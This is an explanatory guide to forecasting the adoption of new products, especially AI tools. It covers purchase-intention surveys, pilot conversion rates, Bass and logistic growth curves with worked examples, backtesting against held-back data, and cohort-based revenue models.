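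### Why people say they will buy and then don't

Companies often ask potential customers whether they will buy a product. Morwitz's review of 60 years of research, *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, concluded that the answers do predict sales, though imperfectly. The answers usually overstate adoption.

Survey respondents often overstate their interest in a new product, partly because saying yes commits them to nothing. They also know little about a product they have never used, and they exaggerate their interest in things they feel they ought to want, such as exercise machines. Goodwin and colleagues add that many people decide only after hearing about other customers' experiences, which they can't do before launch. This lack of information can also lead respondents to understate their future use. Someone asked in 2021 how likely they were to talk to a chatbot every week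 would have had very little to go on, and might well have said "not at all".

The usual remedy is to weight each answer by how often people who gave it about earlier products went on to buy them. Goodwin and colleagues give example weights of 0.96 for the strongest level of intention and 0.36 for the next. Suppose that 10% of respondents say they will definitely buy and another 20% say they probably will. With those weights, the forecast is 0.96 × 10 + 0.36 × 20, or about 17% rather than 30%, if none of the others buy. The right weights for a new kind of product could be much lower, because weights from earlier products apply only if those products are comparable.

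Changing how a survey asks people about buying a product can also improve forecasts. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, found that asking for a probability gives more useful information than asking for a yes or no. Another study asked people how likely they were to have bought a phone with satellite navigation within one month, six months, a year and so on. This produced more accurate forecasts than asking how many months they expected to wait. But the study covered only one product and students at one university, and Goodwin and colleagues note that it had only eight data points to check the forecasts against.

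Answering a survey can change what people do, because those who have predicted their own behaviour tend to act accordingly. MarketingProfs, a marketing publisher, describes three large field studies covering a French online grocer, cars and personal computers. The researchers used the answers of similar surveyed customers to estimate what unsurveyed customers would have said, and compared intentions with behaviour in both groups. They concluded that intentions predict behaviour less well than marketers had thought. A company that calibrates its weights on its own respondents' later purchases will therefore tend to overestimate how well intentions predict what everyone else buys.

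Purchase intentions seem to predict sales better for products that are already on sale. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that combining several intention-based forecasts cut errors by about a third compared with extrapolating past sales. This is encouraging for an established chatbot, whose users know what they are being asked about, but it is weak evidence that intentions work for a product nobody has seen.

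### Pilots, letters of intent and the 95% figure

A business interested in a product may run a pilot, a limited trial before a full purchase. It may also sign a letter of intent, a usually nonbinding statement that it plans to buy. Vendors count both as signs of demand, so a forecaster needs to know how often they lead to sales.

The best-known figure, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, is wrong. It appeared in the headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune newsletter, and its source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's NANDA initiative. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, checked that report and found that the 95% was a share of all the organisations surveyed, not of pilots. Of those organisations, 60% had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into production. The headline counted the 80% that never ran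 a pilot as failures.

The conversion rate from pilot to production was therefore 5 out of 20, or a quarter. Robert Wiblin, who made the same correction, adds that the researchers set a very high bar for success and looked for it within six months. According to the report, companies take two to eighteen months to go from requesting proposals to using a product, so some of the pilots counted as failures may just have been slow.

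A quarter isn't a dependable figure either. If these shares refer to the 52 organisations the researchers interviewed, about ten ran pilots and three succeeded. With a sample that small, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

Another widely repeated result from the report is that tools bought from outside vendors reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. These can't both be success rates for the same pilots, because the overall rate would then be at least 33%, well above a quarter. One of the report's exhibits labels them as shares of deployments, and they add up to 100%, so they may only show that about two thirds of the successful tools came from vendors. This evidence doesn't support using 67% as a success rate in a vendor's sales forecast.

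When a product has no adoption history, the vendor's record with past pilots is a better basis for a forecast. If a quarter of those pilots became contracts and the vendor now has forty under way, the central forecast is ten new customers. The 80% range would be roughly seven to fourteen if the pilots were independent, but it should be wider because a serious fault in the product could make most of them fail at once. The forecast should also allow a realistic time for pilots to become contracts, and it should count a customer that starts with licences for one department as a one-department deployment.

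Letters of intent are harder to use because there is little good public data on how many lead to contracts. A letter that names a price, a date and a budget-holder should count for more than one that only expresses interest, and a letter with a deposit should count for more still. A forecaster without a record of how past letters turned out should use them to decide which companies to ask about, and should not count their total value as revenue.

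Buyer interviews are most useful for finding out what would stop a purchase. One head of procurement told the MIT researchers that the firm would probably wait for its existing supplier to add AI rather than switch to an unknown vendor. A start-up that heard this in several interviews should lower its forecast, although it can't work out by how much from a handful of conversations.

The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they will be using AI six months from now, and their answers have been much more reliable. But the question doesn't name a product, and firms that change their minds in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

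### Predicting ownership from ratings

All of these methods need either comparable products or customers to ask. Ratings of a product's characteristics might be a substitute. Vartanova and colleagues tested whether the number of households that own a technology can be predicted from people's views of how useful, enjoyable and easy to use it is, and how much others influence them to use it.

Their 678 respondents came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. On average, each rated about four of the technologies they recognised, on a scale of 1 to 7. The questions were about people in general, so that non-owners could answer too. In January 2025, the researchers asked a similar group which of the 65 technologies they owned. In 2026, the researchers had two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate the same technologies without web access.

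To test the ratings, they fitted a regression to 64 of the 65 technologies and used it to predict ownership of the remaining one, repeating this for each technology. The regression used the four ratings and the number of years since the technology went on sale.

| Basis for the prediction | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average of the other technologies | 15.1 |
| Age of the technology alone | 14.4 |
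| Age and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Human ratings reduced the error by 17% compared with age alone, a modest gain over a weak baseline. Most of the technologies are rare and a few are very common, so guessing 9% ownership for every technology would have given a mean error of about 13 percentage points, calculated from the published ownership figures. That guess is more accurate than age alone and nearly as accurate as the human ratings.

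The language models did far better, but that may be because their training data by 2026 would have included evidence that wireless earbuds had caught on and self-tying shoes hadn't. The survey's exact ownership figures had never been published, but a model could still have rated earbuds as easy to use partly because its training data showed they were popular.

Vartanova and colleagues looked for signs that knowledge of outcomes was leaking into the ratings by comparing older and newer versions of each model on sixteen products launched in 2024 and early 2025. The newer versions did not rate successes higher and failures lower than the older versions did, as they should have if there were a leak. This check couldn't cover the original 65 technologies, because even the older versions' training data included how those had fared.

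The social influence ratings add to the suspicion, because the two models agreed with each other but hardly at all with the human raters. Vartanova and colleagues think the models interpreted the question as asking how widely people use a product, which is nearly what the regression was meant to predict. For a product that hasn't launched, it is safer to assume an error closer to the human raters' 12 points, and even that may be too low because those raters had seen which products were common.

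The ratings also failed to predict changes in ownership, such as the 13-point gain for video doorbells and the 5-point loss for smart speakers. Assuming that ownership in 2025 would be the same as in 2022 gave a mean error of 3.2 points. Using the 2022 level and the technology's age reduced this to 2.6, and adding any of the three sets of ratings left it at about 2.6. None of the models with ratings clearly beat the no-change forecast. Three years is a short time, and ownership of most of the technologies barely changed, so ratings may do better over a longer period.

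Vartanova and colleagues then used the language models' ratings to predict ownership in 2027 for eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026.

| Product | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic chef's knife | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Countertop cooking robot (Posha) | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Bone-conduction music lollipop | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Microbe-based kitchen composter | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Pocket food-allergen detector | 1.8% | 3.8% |
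| Earbud that records brain activity | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Humanoid home robot (1X Neo) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Home compactor for soft plastic | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Always-listening AI wristband (Bee) | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Device that blocks microphones | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Humanoid robot for developers (Unitree R1) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The ordering is believable, but many of the adoption levels look too high. If 1% of US households owned a 1X Neo in 2027, one company would have sold more than a million humanoid robots. The levels are probably too high because most of the 65 original technologies are whole categories that had been on sale for years, such as smart locks, while the eleven are individual products in their first or second year. A forecaster could still use the ratings to rank product ideas and take the adoption levels from a reference class.

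The method doesn't apply directly to business purchases. The ratings describe how a product seems to its would-be users, but in a company the person who signs the contract may never use it. For business buyers, enjoyment probably matters less, and integration, security and payback matter more. The main regression also leaves out price and whether support is available, which business buyers ask about early. Firms can also adopt a product partially, unlike a household buying a smart lock, so a firm with 5,000 employees may own only ten licences.

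A business version would need adoption figures by firm size for several dozen business products, including some that failed. It would also need the people who approve purchases to rate the products on criteria such as how much work they take to install and how soon they pay for themselves.

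## Fit a growth curve and test how far it can be trusted

Once a product has a few periods of adoption data, forecasters can fit a growth curve and extend it into the future. The curve nearly always fits the past well, but a good fit is weak evidence for the forecast because early data hardly constrain where adoption will level off.

### The Bass model

The best-known curve for new products comes from a 1969 paper by the marketing researcher Frank Bass. In his equation, F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so it always runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying F by the ceiling, which is the share of the population that will eventually adopt, gives the share of the whole population that has adopted so far.

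People who haven't adopted yet do so at a rate of p + qF. The constant p stands for outside influences such as advertising and news, which work from the first day. The term qF stands for the influence of earlier adopters, so it starts at zero and grows as they become more numerous. Only a fraction 1 − F of eventual adopters is still left to adopt, which gives:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

To solve this, move everything containing F to one side and integrate from F = 0 at launch:

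ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

Rearranging gives adoption at any time t:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

New adoption, (p + qF)(1 − F), peaks when F = ½ − p/(2q), at time ln(q/p) / (p + q). If p is larger than q, new adoption falls from launch onwards. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as an example.

Many forecasters start from p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, the averages associated with *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which combined 213 applications from 15 articles. With these values, new adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 = 6.2 years, when adoption has reached 46% of the ceiling. About 11% of all eventual adopters join in the peak year. Halving either p or q delays the peak by about two years.

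The logistic curve is the Bass curve with p set to zero, so it grows only if there are already some adopters. The Gompertz curve, F(t) = exp(−b exp(−ct)), grows fastest at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic, and then takes longer to approach the ceiling, so it suits a product with many late adopters.

The logit slope is constant on a logistic curve, but on a Bass curve it equals q + p/F, so it falls as adoption rises. With the average values of p and q, it is 0.98 when adoption is at 5% of the ceiling and 0.44 at half the ceiling. If a new product gets most of its early customers through advertising, its early slope will therefore overstate how fast it can spread later.

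A fitted curve can't establish that q measures the strength of word of mouth, as Van den Bulte and Stremersch explain in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* (2003). Suppose each firm buys an AI tool as soon as it is accurate enough for that firm's work, and the accuracy firms require follows a bell curve. If the tool improves steadily, adoption will trace an S-curve even if no firm ever hears about another's experience.

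Van den Bulte and Stremersch looked for signs of both processes by comparing the ratio q/p for consumer durables across 28 countries. The ratio was higher where incomes were more unequal, as one would expect if people buy once they can afford to. It was also higher for products with competing technical standards, which is consistent with buyers watching what others choose. So both processes probably affect adoption. The distinction matters to a vendor considering a low launch price, because early customers bring in later ones only if buyers imitate each other.

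### What the average values are worth

The averages depend on how researchers calculate them. Farley and Lehmann's *Cross-national "Laws" and Differences in Market Response* (1994) reports averages of p = 0.02 and q = 0.35 for the same 213 models, after adjusting for differences between the studies. These values move the peak from 6.2 years to 7.7.

A different collection of products can move the predicted peak much further. For their forecast of electric cars in Germany, Maier and Scherer took starting values from a later list of products. Their central values were about 0.003 for p and 0.25 for q, which put the peak about 17 years after launch. They let q range from roughly 0.05 to 0.7 because past products had varied so much.

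Imitation seems to be stronger for business products than for consumer ones. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists as a general finding that q is higher for industrial and medical innovations than for consumer durables. As an indication of the size of the difference, Farley and Lehmann report that product type shifted q over a range equal to 0.8 times its average, or about 0.28. If that range were centred on the average, q would be 0.21 for the slowest product type and 0.49 for the fastest. With p = 0.02, new adoption would peak after about ten years for the slowest type and six for the fastest.

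This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that businesses are always slow. In the same analysis, researchers' choices of what else to include in the model shifted q over a range of 1.8 times its average, more than twice the effect of product type. The industrial and medical group also includes equipment such as hospital scanners. Hospitals are few, and their staff meet at conferences and read the same journals, so they have much more opportunity to copy one another than a million small firms do. For an AI product aimed at businesses, trying a q above the consumer average seems reasonable, but assuming that the product will spread faster overall does not, because the ceiling and the starting date may also differ.

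The adoption of older durable goods is a weak guide to the adoption of software. A household in 1960 had to save up for a dishwasher and then kept it for years, whereas a chatbot is free to start using and easy to abandon. Software also keeps changing after people adopt it.

The average curve would have badly underestimated consumer adoption of AI. It reaches only 15% of the ceiling three years after launch, so even with a ceiling of 100% it would have forecast 15% adoption. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, about half of the people in the Real-Time Population Survey were using generative AI outside work. The Census Bureau's figure for firms that month was 17.3%, which is close to the same 15% forecast. But Ramp's figure at the end of the year was 47%, so the match may only reflect the choice of survey.

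Van Den Bulte (2000), in *New product diffusion acceleration*, found that newer household goods have spread faster over the long run, though he thought earlier evidence for such a trend was scant and its methods weak. Forecasters can't work out from this trend how much to raise p and q for a particular AI product. Published values of p and q also leave out most failed products, so Lilien and colleagues advise allowing separately for the chance that a product fails.

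### Estimating p and q

With a few years of sales data, a forecaster can fit the Bass model in a spreadsheet. The first step is to divide the new adopters in each period by the potential adopters who remained at its start. In the model, this rate equals p plus q times the share that had already adopted, so plotting the rate against that share should give a straight line with intercept p and slope q. Lilien and colleagues recommend at least four observations and note that this method doesn't require knowing the launch date.

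Suppose a product gains 30,000, 40,200 and 52,700 customers in its first three years. If one million people will eventually adopt it, the yearly adoption rates among those who haven't yet done so are 3.0%, 4.1% and 5.7%, and a line fitted to those rates gives p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. If only 500,000 will adopt it, a line fits the same sales almost as well, with p = 0.06 and q = 0.45.

The two versions give similar forecasts for the fourth year, 67,000 and 64,000 new customers, but their totals by the end of the eighth year are 588,000 and 434,000. A fourth observation would help a little to tell them apart, but the noise in real sales could easily hide a difference of 3,000.

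More sophisticated methods estimate the ceiling along with p and q. Bass used ordinary least squares, regressing new adopters on cumulative adopters and their square. According to Langrené and colleagues, this tends to underestimate q, and many researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares, which fits the S-curve directly. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed sales most probable, can be more precise but depends on choosing the right probability distribution. None of these methods can make up for data that contain too little information.

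### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) tested what happens when researchers estimate the ceiling from the data. It noted that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. These estimates implied that a product had almost finished growing, regardless of when the data ended.

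They then repeatedly fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding later data each time. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. If that pattern continued while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by more than 40% and q would fall by half.

Van den Bulte and Lilien found about the same drift in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise, so the drift can occur even when the model is correct. In realistic conditions the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The errors were larger when the data were noisier, when there were fewer observations, and when adoption was further from its true ceiling, all of which are typical of a new AI product.

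More flexible curves don't solve this either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimated ceiling can also drift downwards, depending on how lopsided the pattern of new adoption is. On real data, their more flexible model beat the Bass model one period ahead but lost accuracy faster at two and three periods. The simpler curve is usually safer for a long-range forecast from a short series.

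The Census Bureau's figures for US firms show how little a forecaster can learn from a year of data. The usable series starts at 17.3% in November 2025, when the question changed, and reaches 24.6% in early October 2026. Each curve in the table passes exactly through both figures.

| Curve | Ceiling | October 2027 | October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 100% | 35% | 60% |
| Logistic | 60% | 34% | 49% |
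| Logistic | 40% | 31% | 38% |
| Gompertz | 100% | 34% | 52% |

Halfway between the two surveys, the four curves differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. That is far less than the noise in a single survey, so the surveys in between can't show which curve is right. Yet their forecasts for three years ahead differ by more than 20 points.

The next year's data will help somewhat. By May 2027, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 31%, and the one with a ceiling of 40% reaches 29%. An average of six surveys might barely distinguish the two, but it would be unlikely to rule out a ceiling of 60%.

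Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 study that reports unbiased estimates from sales data that stop before the peak. The study used a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of p, q and the ceiling and keeps refining the best ones. This can help when ordinary software settles on a poor fit. In the Census example, however, all four curves already fit well, so a better search would not help.

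Lilien and colleagues advise estimating the ceiling from outside evidence, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and using the sales data only for p and q. For business AI, the outside evidence could be the share of firms with a plausible use for the product. Since that share can change too, it's better to assign probabilities to several ceilings. If ceilings of 40%, 60% and 100% have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the logistic forecasts for October 2029 average 51%. The forecasts range from 38% to 60%, which is more informative than the average, but this range doesn't yet include uncertainty about the slope.

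### Borrowing data from other segments

When a segment has little data, the forecaster can use data from other segments. In Bayesian statistics, the forecaster starts with a range of likely values, called a prior, and narrows or shifts it as data arrive. A hierarchical model does this for several segments at once by assuming that their values vary around a common average.

Take a vendor that sells an AI feature to several industries. In the established ones, the logit slope averages 0.5 and typically varies by about 0.15 either way (one standard deviation). The vendor has just entered the legal market, where two small surveys give a slope of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The weight on the law firms' own data is the variance between industries divided by the total variance:

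0.15² / (0.15² + 0.3²) = 0.2

The pooled slope is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.58. If 5% of law firms have adopted the feature and the ceiling is 100%, a slope of 0.9 would take adoption to 44% in three years, while the pooled slope would take it to 23%. If another year of data still gave a slope of 0.9 but cut the standard error to 0.1, the weight on the law firms' data would rise to 0.69 and the pooled slope to 0.78.

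A full hierarchical model also estimates the common average and the variation between segments, and it can pool p, q and the ceiling in the same way. Talukdar, Sudhir and Ainslie (2002), in *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries*, study several products and countries together, which is useful to a company choosing which country to enter next, before it has sales there.

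Pooling makes an estimate less accurate when a segment really is different from the others. If the vendor's other customers were accountants and insurers, pooling would have lowered an accurate early estimate for software developers. Consumers and businesses can share a model if the forecaster measures both in the same way, but two groups provide almost no evidence about how much groups vary. It is better to pool several consumer segments and several business segments.

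The prior can also come from earlier products, as Sultan and colleagues proposed, and be refined using characteristics of the new product. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch tended to have a lower p and a later peak. Adding this gap to a Bayesian forecast significantly improved its accuracy early in a product's life. AI features often launch within months of their development, which would suggest a higher p, although a finding about household goods may well not apply to software.

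Maier and Scherer show how a forecast changes as data arrive. Their first forecast for German electric cars, based only on earlier products, had an extremely wide range, which narrowed a great deal with five and a half years of data. When they fitted the same type of curve without a prior, its 95% ranges were far too narrow and moved drastically as they added later data.

Even so, they couldn't estimate the ceiling. They fixed it at 41 million privately owned cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric. Other ceilings changed the first forecast but made little difference to the updated one up to 2040, because new adoption in the model didn't peak until about 2056. A poor guess about the ceiling matters little if the forecast ends long before adoption gets near any plausible ceiling. This is no longer the case for ChatGPT or for AI use by large firms, where adoption is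 already nearer a plausible ceiling.

### A test on solar panels

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared the Bass model with models of individual households' decisions, using records of rooftop solar installations in Austin, Texas, from 2004 to 2013. They fitted each model to the first 33 quarters and used it to forecast the next five.

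Their preferred model is a choice model, in which each household decides whether to install panels now or wait, based on how much money it would save and how many neighbours within a mile already have panels. The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of actual installations.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Choice model, households look ahead | 15.6% |
| Model of each household's adoption rate | 21.8% |
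| Choice model, households ignore future neighbours | 26.4% |
| Choice model, households don't look ahead | 43.4% |
| Bass model | 47.2% |

The Bass model did badly because installations were still at an early stage. The fitted values, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 per quarter, imply a peak about 24 years after the start of the data, so most of the S-curve lay beyond the data Souyris and colleagues had.

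The choice model's measured advantage over the Bass model is probably too large, though, because Souyris and colleagues tried 30 versions and chose one partly for its accuracy on the same five quarters. Some of that accuracy could be luck that wouldn't carry over to the next five. Still, even the worst of the 30 versions had an error of 38%, which was lower than the Bass model's. In a separate check, replacing the number of neighbours with its logarithm raised the error to 55%, which was higher than the Bass model's, so the benefit of modelling individual decisions depends on getting such details right.

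The comparison also lacks a naive forecast, such as one that assumes installations continue at the latest rate. Without one, it's hard to judge whether 15.6% is impressive.

A lack of data makes this approach hard to apply to AI products. The choice model needed each home's value, electricity use and roof characteristics, and the location of every earlier installation. A vendor might have comparable records about its own customers, but outside forecasters rarely do. They can still forecast adoption separately for groups with different reasons to adopt, and include known future events such as the end of a discount.

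### What breaks a fitted curve

Extending a curve assumes that whatever produced the past growth will continue. AI products violate this assumption often, and in several ways.

A new model release can make a product useful to people who had no use for it before, which raises the ceiling on adoption and may also speed it up. If every release adds its own small S-curve, the total can rise in nearly a straight line for years. A single logistic curve fitted to that total will keep predicting a slowdown that doesn't happen.

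Price changes are easier to model. In the generalised Bass model, the forecaster multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor that depends on changes in price and advertising. If each 1% price cut speeds up adoption by 2%, a 20% cut raises the rate by 40% in that period. The factor returns to normal once the price stops falling, and the ceiling on total adoption stays the same. A fixed ceiling may be adequate for a modest discount, but not when a paid feature becomes free, because many people who would never have paid will now try it.

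Customers also respond to price changes before they happen. When Souyris and colleagues simulated a solar rebate with a deadline announced in advance, installations sped up before the deadline and dropped afterwards. A curve fitted to the months before a subscription price rise would similarly project a temporary rush to sign up as a lasting trend.

When a vendor installs a feature by default, access jumps on one day, so there is no S-curve to fit. It's best to forecast access from the vendor's release plans and fit a curve only to usage among people with access.

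A later product can also replace the one in the forecast. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension of the Bass model in which each generation of a product takes customers from the one before. If an older product would have reached 60% of its ceiling by now, but its successor has reached half of its own, the older product's sales are at only 30% of its ceiling. A successor to a named AI model may arrive within months, before there are enough data to fit a curve. A forecast for a brand such as ChatGPT lasts longer because new models replace old ones under the same name.

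The standard Bass curve never falls because it counts cumulative first adoptions, but the number of weekly users or paying subscribers can fall as people leave. One version of the model adds a constant rate of leaving and treats those who leave as potential adopters again. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, use settles at 76% of the original ceiling if 10% of users leave each year, and at 35% if 30% leave. Sales data can count the same adopter more than once. Maier and Scherer warn that cumulative registrations of new electric cars overstate the number of owners, because they count replacement cars as new adoptions.

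Sometimes the growth rate changes and nobody is sure why. German electric car adoption sped up sharply around the middle of 2020, when the government also raised its subsidy. Maier and Scherer discarded the earlier data and started their curve in July 2020. That was sensible, but they could do it only because the change had already appeared in the data. A forecast made in early 2020 would have been much too low.

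### Hide the latest data and forecast them

The most direct way to test a curve is to fit it to all but the latest data and see how well it forecasts the data left out. For example, suppose that on 6 October 2025 a forecaster had fitted logistic curves to two figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, 500 million at the end of March and 800 million that day. The table compares these curves with two naive forecasts, in millions of users.

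| Forecast made on 6 October 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 800 |
| Same number added per day | 1,030 | 1,370 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1 billion | 920 | 980 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 2 billion | 1,060 | 1,420 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 5 billion | 1,120 | 1,730 |
| Announced figure | 900 | 1,200 |

In February, the curve with a ceiling of 1 billion was off by only 2%. Choosing that ceiling on this evidence would have ruled out growth beyond 1 billion, but seven months later ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users. With a ceiling of 5 billion, the September forecast was 44% too high. On both dates, the straight line was more accurate than either of the curves with higher ceilings.

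This example shows why a single test date isn't enough. One product and two rounded figures are too little to conclude that straight lines are better in general. A fuller test goes as follows.

1. Decide how far ahead the real forecast must look, and hold back at least that much data. If the series is too short for this, the curve hasn't passed a test at the horizon that matters.
2. Choose the type of curve and the ceilings using only the earlier data. If you compare several versions on the held-back data, keep a further stretch for testing the winner, which Souyris and colleagues did not do.
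3. Forecast the held-back data with the naive methods too: no change, the same number of new adopters per period, and the same percentage growth.
4. Repeat from several starting dates, moving forward a few months each time. Record the errors at each distance ahead separately, since a curve that works for six months may be useless at two years.
5. Count how often the actual figure fell inside the forecast's 80% range. If it did so only half the time, widen the range.

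Some series aren't worth extrapolating as far as a forecaster would like, or at all. These rules rest partly on judgement, but they would have prevented most of the errors described here.

- With fewer than four comparable observations, don't fit a curve. Use a reference class.
- Don't estimate the ceiling from the series until new adoption has clearly peaked and has fallen for several periods. Even then, check for an outside cause, such as a price rise or a pause between model releases.
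- If plausible ceilings lead to different decisions, don't give a single number. For US firms, this rule permits a forecast of 31% to 35% for October 2027 but not a single figure for 2029.
- Leave out the latest observation and fit the curve again. Maier and Scherer found that one unusual figure at the end of a series can shift the whole forecast, and they recommend waiting for more data before updating.
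- After a change in definition, price or distribution, use only the data from after the change. If that leaves too few observations, go back to the first rule.
- If the curve loses to a straight line on the held-back data, use the straight line, and only for as far ahead as the test covered.

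## Build the forecast from users, accounts and spending

A growth curve forecasts the total number of adopters directly. A component model instead multiplies quantities that a forecaster can estimate separately, such as how many people hear about a product and what share of them keep using it. This method works with little or no historical data, and it can convert the number of adopters into a revenue estimate. If the forecast is wrong, the forecaster can find the input that caused the error.

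### The consumer calculation

A consumer product's monthly revenue is the number of people reached × the share who try it × the share who keep using it × the share of those users who pay × the price. The table applies this to an imaginary AI language tutor with a free version, using invented numbers. The forecaster thinks each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Central guess | 80% range | Monthly revenue across that range |
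|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 20 million | 16–25 million | $230,000–$360,000 |
| Share who try it | 10% | 6.7–15% | $190,000–$430,000 |
| Share still using it four months later | 20% | 10–40% | $140,000–$580,000 |
| Share of users who pay | 6% | 2.4–15% | $120,000–$720,000 |
| Monthly price | $12 | $9.60–$15 | $230,000–$360,000 |

The central guesses give 2 million people who try the tutor, 400,000 users, 24,000 subscribers and revenue of $288,000 a month. A 10% error in any one input changes revenue by 10%, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. Here the share who pay adds the most uncertainty to the revenue forecast, while the share who stay adds the most to a forecast of users. A small trial that charges a real price would improve the revenue forecast more than a better estimate of the audience would.

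### The business calculation

For a business product, monthly revenue is eligible firms × share that buy × seats per buyer × (seat price + share of seats used × metered spending per used seat) × share renewed. Metered spending is the part a customer pays based on how much work the AI does. The next table, again with invented numbers, forecasts revenue just after the first annual renewal for an imaginary accountancy assistant sold to firms at $20 per seat per month plus metered charges.

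| Input | Central guess | 80% range | Monthly revenue across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible firms | 40,000 | 35,000–45,000 | $2.8–3.5 million |
| Share that buy | 5% | 2–8% | $1.3–5.0 million |
| Seats per buyer | 50 | 20–100 | $1.3–6.3 million |
| Share of seats used | 50% | 25–80% | $2.5–4.0 million |
| Metered spending per used seat | $30 | $5–$90 | $2.0–5.9 million |
| Share renewed | 90% | 75–95% | $2.6–3.3 million |

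The central guesses give 2,000 customers, 100,000 seats and $3.15 million a month. The forecast is most sensitive to the number of seats per buyer, and an average of 50 could come from many small buyers and a few very large ones. If 1,990 firms bought 25 seats each and ten firms bought about 5,000 each, those ten would hold half the seats. The forecaster would do better to list the likely large buyers by name and estimate the probability that each will buy.

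The share of seats used can affect revenue at renewal, because customers pay for unused seats but may not renew them once they notice. If every renewing customer kept only the seats it used, revenue would be $2.25 million instead of $3.15 million. A forecaster who lowers the estimate of use should therefore lower the renewal rate too.

### Cohorts and retention curves

Both calculations use a single number for customers who stay, but that number depends on how long ago they joined. A cohort is a group of customers who joined in the same period. Its retention curve, the share still active at each point after joining, usually falls steeply at first and then flattens.

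The marketing researchers Peter Fader and Bruce Hardie explained this shape in 2007 with a simple model. Each customer has a fixed chance of leaving each month, but the chance differs from one customer to the next. Those most likely to leave go first, so retention among the rest improves even if nobody becomes more loyal. If the chances of leaving follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b, then the share of remaining customers who stay through month t is:

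r(t) = (b + t − 1) / (a + b + t − 1)

With a and b both equal to 1, customers' monthly chances of leaving are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the customers stay through the first month, two thirds of those through the second, and three quarters of those through the third. At rates that follow this pattern, 33% of the cohort remains after two months, 20% after four and 8% after twelve. A forecaster who saw the first two months and assumed a constant rate of leaving would expect about 0.1% to remain after a year.

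Suppose the language tutor follows this curve and the 2 million people who try it arrive evenly over the year, about 167,000 a month. Adding up those who remain from all twelve monthly cohorts gives 517,000 users at the end of the year. That is more than the 400,000 in the first calculation, which assumed everyone had joined four months earlier. If just as many people try it in the second year, the total rises to 629,000, but only 112,000 of those users joined in the first year. The total can keep growing while most people who try the product leave, but it would fall sharply if new people stopped trying it.

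Fader, Hardie and Daniel McCarthy later used cohorts to value companies, including the satellite broadcaster Dish Network, from their published customer numbers. The method forecasts how many customers will join in each period, applies a retention curve to each cohort, multiplies the number of customers who remain by their expected spending and adds up the cohorts. Comparing cohorts at the same age also shows whether retention is improving, which can't be seen by comparing all of this year's customers with all of last year's, because long-standing customers are more loyal on average.

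Metered customers are harder to model because they can leave without cancelling. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Anthropic's customer count might not have changed. For metered products, a forecaster needs to track each cohort's spending as well as its size.

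### ChatGPT's paying subscribers

ChatGPT gives a rough benchmark for the share of users who pay. In February 2026, it had 50 million consumer subscribers, more than 5% of its weekly users, based on figures Search Engine Land reported. By December, about 8% of weekly users were paying, though that count may include business users.

Growth in paying subscribers is harder to measure because earlier counts disagree. Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), a blog post that credits The Information, puts the number at about 35 million in July 2025. That implies growth of 84% a year up to February 2026. Fortune (2025) was still citing 20 million in October 2025, probably from an older announcement. Using 20 million as the starting point would make growth look several times faster.

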